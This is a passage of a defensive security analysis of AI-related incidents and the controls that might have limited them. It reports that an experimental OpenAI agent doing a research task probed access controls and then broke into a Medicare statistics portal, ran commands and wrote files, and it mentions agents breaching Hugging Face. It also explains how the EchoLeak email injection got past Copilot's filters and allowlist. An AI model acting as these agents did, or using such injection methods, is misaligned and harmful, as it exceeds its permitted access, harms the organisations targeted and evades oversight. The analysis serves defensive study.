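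OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate in hindsight. It improved its searches for this behaviour after seeing the incident, and it gives no false-alarm rate, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle a new kind of attack among thousands of harmless runs. An earlier page would have helped only if somebody had stopped the tests. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the people who investigated it had already found the message board.

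## What have other incidents shown?

So many controls failed in the Hugging Face intrusion that it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. Four other incidents are easier to learn from because each mainly tests one thing: limits on what an assistant may read and send, control of credentials, segmentation, or detection across organisations. Any claim about what a missing control would have done is still a guess, though some of these guesses are much safer than others.

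### EchoLeak: data that an assistant could read and send

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using their own emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal that data by sending one email. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question, hidden instructions in it could make the answer carry confidential data out of the company without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

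*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past several defences. One filter checked incoming text for injected instructions but missed these. Another removed links from Copilot's answers but didn't recognise the kind the attack used. The browser could load content only from a list of approved places, but the list included a Microsoft service that could pass the data on. The two filters failed because they had to recognise hostile text, which an attacker can rewrite until it passes. The list failed because, as with the egress rules discussed earlier, an approved destination can still receive the wrong data.

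Cell labels would have helped only a little, because they could have limited the theft only to what the user was allowed to read, and a finance director is allowed to read a great deal. David C likes a rule under which a model drops to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. That rule would very probably have stopped the attack whatever its wording, but with the same loss of usefulness as for the claims assistant.

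A cheaper control is to stop answers from loading outside content automatically. Reddy and Gujral's account supports this control fairly well, because without automatic loading the user would have had to click a link, making the attack harder but not impossible.

Researchers found this flaw before anyone is known to have used it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it and that customers needed to do nothing. Because Microsoft runs the service, a customer would struggle to verify alone that nobody had exploited the flaw. It would need retrieval records showing which outside emails Copilot had used in which answers. Network records would be less useful, because requests to Microsoft addresses look ordinary in an office that uses Microsoft software.

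EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that this kind of theft is possible in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Salesloft Drift: credentials that worked for anyone

The sales-software company Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat product that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens that gave access to those records. The law firm McDermott reports in *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* that intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

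Between 8 and 18 August, the thieves used the stolen tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts. Because the tokens were valid, they didn't need to trick the chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. According to the security company Wiz, the thieves also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August.

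Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which cancelled the old tokens. The notice didn't mention that anyone had stolen the tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, and customers learned of the theft from Google on 26 August. The six-day delay mattered because the thieves were searching the copied records for passwords and cloud access keys, according to a summary of Google's advisory in TheNote's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. A customer who reconnected Drift on the first day had cut off the thieves' access to Salesforce but had no clear reason to replace passwords the thieves already had.

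The same summary says that the thieves deleted their query jobs to hide their activity, but that logs remained for investigators. So evidence of the bulk copying existed, but many victims either had no alert on it or had nobody who acted on the alert.

Short-lived credentials would have helped less than one might expect, because the thieves also took refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. If the thieves had all the credentials by the end of June, those credentials still worked at least 39 days later.

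Accepting Drift's tokens only from Salesloft's own network addresses would have been a better control. Okta, which sells sign-in software, reported in September 2025 that an attacker had tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed, because the account accepted connections only from approved addresses. Okta has an interest in advertising its own security, and one company is a small sample. But this is still stronger evidence than any of the other three cases offers, because the control stopped a real attack. The control would have failed if the thieves could have worked from Salesloft's own servers.

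Narrower rights would also have reduced the loss. A sales chatbot has to save a visitor's name and question, but it rarely needs to export years of support cases. An hourly limit on records, like the one for the claims assistant, would probably have caught a bulk export on its first day. This is less certain, because a thief with ten days and hundreds of victims may have been willing to export slowly enough to stay under the limit.

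The insurer could be exposed in the same way as Drift's customers even if it runs no model itself. Its list of agents should therefore include outside products that hold credentials for its data, and record the address each one connects from and the person who can cut off its access.

### Ray: clusters open to the internet

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across a group of machines called a cluster. Its designers assumed that operators would run it on a closed network of trusted programs, so it didn't require users to sign in. The security company Oligo found a campaign, running from September 2023 to March 2024, in which attackers took over clusters that operators had left open to the internet.

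In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported a second campaign in November 2025 that used the same weakness. According to the security news site BeyondMachines, over 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet by then, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. The attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency, steal data and credentials, flood other sites with traffic and take over more clusters.

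The 230,000 figure counts servers that an attacker could reach, not victims. Part of the increase may come from Ray's growing popularity or from differences in counting. Even so, many clusters were clearly still exposed after the first campaign. One reason may be that operators were waiting for a patch that Ray's developers didn't plan to write, because they disputed that the missing sign-in was a flaw.

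In both campaigns, an outside security company raised the alarm. A cluster without sign-in can record that a job started and where the request came from, but not who sent it, so its own records are weak evidence of a takeover. To detect the takeover, an operator would have had to notice unexplained load on the machines or unfamiliar connections in the network flow records.

Segmentation is almost certainly the right control here, because a firewall that refuses connections from the internet would have kept these attackers from reaching the clusters directly. Checking that the firewall enforces its rules is enough to establish this, without an experiment.

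The case is much weaker after a break-in. An intruder who takes over another program in the same segment can control every machine in an open cluster without a password. Default-deny egress would have made it harder for attackers to make money from the hijacked machines or spread from them, but in one wave attackers delivered their software through GitLab, a code-hosting service that many AI teams have good reasons to approve.

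Ray's designers were right that a closed network would have prevented these takeovers, but zero trust is meant to replace reliance on a closed network. Ray now supports token authentication, and an advisory on GitLab recommends that operators enable it. Operators should use both a firewall to block outsiders and tokens to protect against a compromised machine on the same network.

### The Medicare portal: nobody noticed for weeks

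In June 2026, OpenAI was training an experimental model on research questions. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Although it had no account there, it ran commands, read internal files and wrote files to the server.

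| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
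| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

Some accounts date the intrusion to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

For the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia detected the breach. OpenAI found it only because the company searched its old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Services Australia didn't find it at all. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have stayed undiscovered without the company's email. The prime minister said that investigators would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

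OpenAI failed to give notice for the next 29 days. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted more facts before it contacted anyone, and he conceded that even partial information would have been better. The wait didn't make the notice reliable. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's statement of 28 September, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes, says that the model retrieved some. Perhaps the review found more between those dates. Anyone who receives such a notice should treat it as provisional and replace every credential the affected system held, even if the notice reports no evidence that credentials were accessed.

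The notice then went unread for another 35 hours because Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. A company can fix the inbox delay cheaply by publishing an urgent-report contact that pages someone.

#### Which control would have limited it?

On OpenAI's side, a list of approved destinations would have been little use, because a model researching public spending would be expected to visit a government statistics site. A proxy that let the agent fetch published pages and refused everything else would probably have helped, though this is far from certain. The agent attacked the portal through its public interface, and the proxy might not have distinguished the attack from an elaborate search. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government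 websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring, but does not give enough detail to show whether such controls would have stopped the attack.

The server was probably the better place to detect the agent. A machine that publishes statistics should rarely run a new command or gain an unexpected file, so an alert on either would raise few false alarms. If the server recorded those events and sent them to a SIEM, a simple fixed rule would have had a good chance of catching the agent that morning. The main uncertainty is whether the server recorded them.

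Australian officials say the portal holds only totals and is separate from the systems that process individual claims. That separation limited what anyone could steal from the portal, but there is no sign that the agent tried to cross it, so the incident didn't test it. The agent did try to get past the institute's access controls, which, by OpenAI's account, withstood the attempts. It then moved on to an easier target. OpenAI could have treated the blocked attempts as a warning, since a model that is looking up public statistics has no reason to keep trying to get past access controls.

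#### Would a reporting law have helped?

Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The length of that period is still unclear. If it were three days from discovery, OpenAI would have had to send its email by 15 August, which would have saved 26 of the 83 days. The 54 days before OpenAI documented the incident would have passed anyway, because a reporting period can't start until somebody notices the incident.

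The government also seems to recognise that problem. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Home Affairs department has ordered a survey of government systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that an AI agent could exploit.

Searching old records is the other way to shorten the silent period, but it can be expensive, as OpenAI has found. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It says its review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses about 7,000 GPUs and costs more than $500,000 a day. The insurer's 180 days of events come to 1.7 TB, roughly 29,000 times less, so it could and should routinely run every new detection rule over its whole history.

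### What do surveys and breach studies add?

Four incidents can't show how common these weaknesses are. Surveys try to, but the best-known figures come from companies that sell the remedy.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM, which sells security software and services, sponsored and analysed it. Of the 600 organisations, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked what IBM calls proper AI access controls. Another 8% didn't know whether they had suffered such a breach. The report also found that 63% of the organisations had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Of those with a policy, only 34% regularly checked for unapproved AI.

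In *AI agents* (2025), SailPoint, which sells identity software, reports that 52% of companies could track and audit the data their agents used. The research firm Dimensional Research surveyed 353 IT professionals for the report.

Both questions are loosely worded. "Proper" access controls could mean a sign-in page or a check on every tool call. A company that logs each time an agent connects to a database might say it can track the agent's data, even though those logs don't show which claims the agent read. The insurer would have answered yes to both questions on the afternoon its assistant emailed out injury notes.

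#### Why the 97% doesn't show that access controls work

IBM's 97% figure does not prove that missing controls cause breaches. It covers 13% of 600 organisations, or 78, of which about 76 lacked the controls and two had them. To learn whether the controls made a difference, we would also need to know how many of the other 522 lacked them. The table shows the results for three possible values of that number.

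| Share of the other 522 without controls | AI breaches among organisations without controls | AI breaches among organisations with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 1% |
| 97% | 13% | 11% |
| 99% | 13% | 29% |

The 97% is the same in all three rows, but the controls look excellent in the first, make almost no difference in the second, and look harmful in the third. The last two rows also include so few organisations with controls that one more breach would change the result a lot.

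Even with the missing number, we couldn't tell whether the restrictions themselves helped. Companies that restrict their AI systems tend to have larger security teams, better backups and more cautious managers, any of which could prevent a breach or reduce its cost. IBM found that breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of unapproved AI than at those with little or none, but organisations that have lost track of their AI tools have probably lost track of other things too, which could also explain the difference.

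Surveys can count only the breaches that somebody noticed, which distorts the figures in the opposite direction. If a researcher had asked Services Australia in July 2026 whether an AI agent had broken into any of its systems, the agency would have said no in good faith. An organisation that improves its monitoring may therefore report more incidents than before, and more than a careless competitor, even though it loses less data.

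A more convincing study would examine one attack that hit many organisations in the same way, such as the Drift thefts. Researchers could compare the data losses of customers who restricted where the tokens worked with those of customers who didn't. With hundreds of organisations involved, a large effect should be visible, provided that enough of them disclose their settings and that those the thieves failed to rob also come forward, as Okta did.
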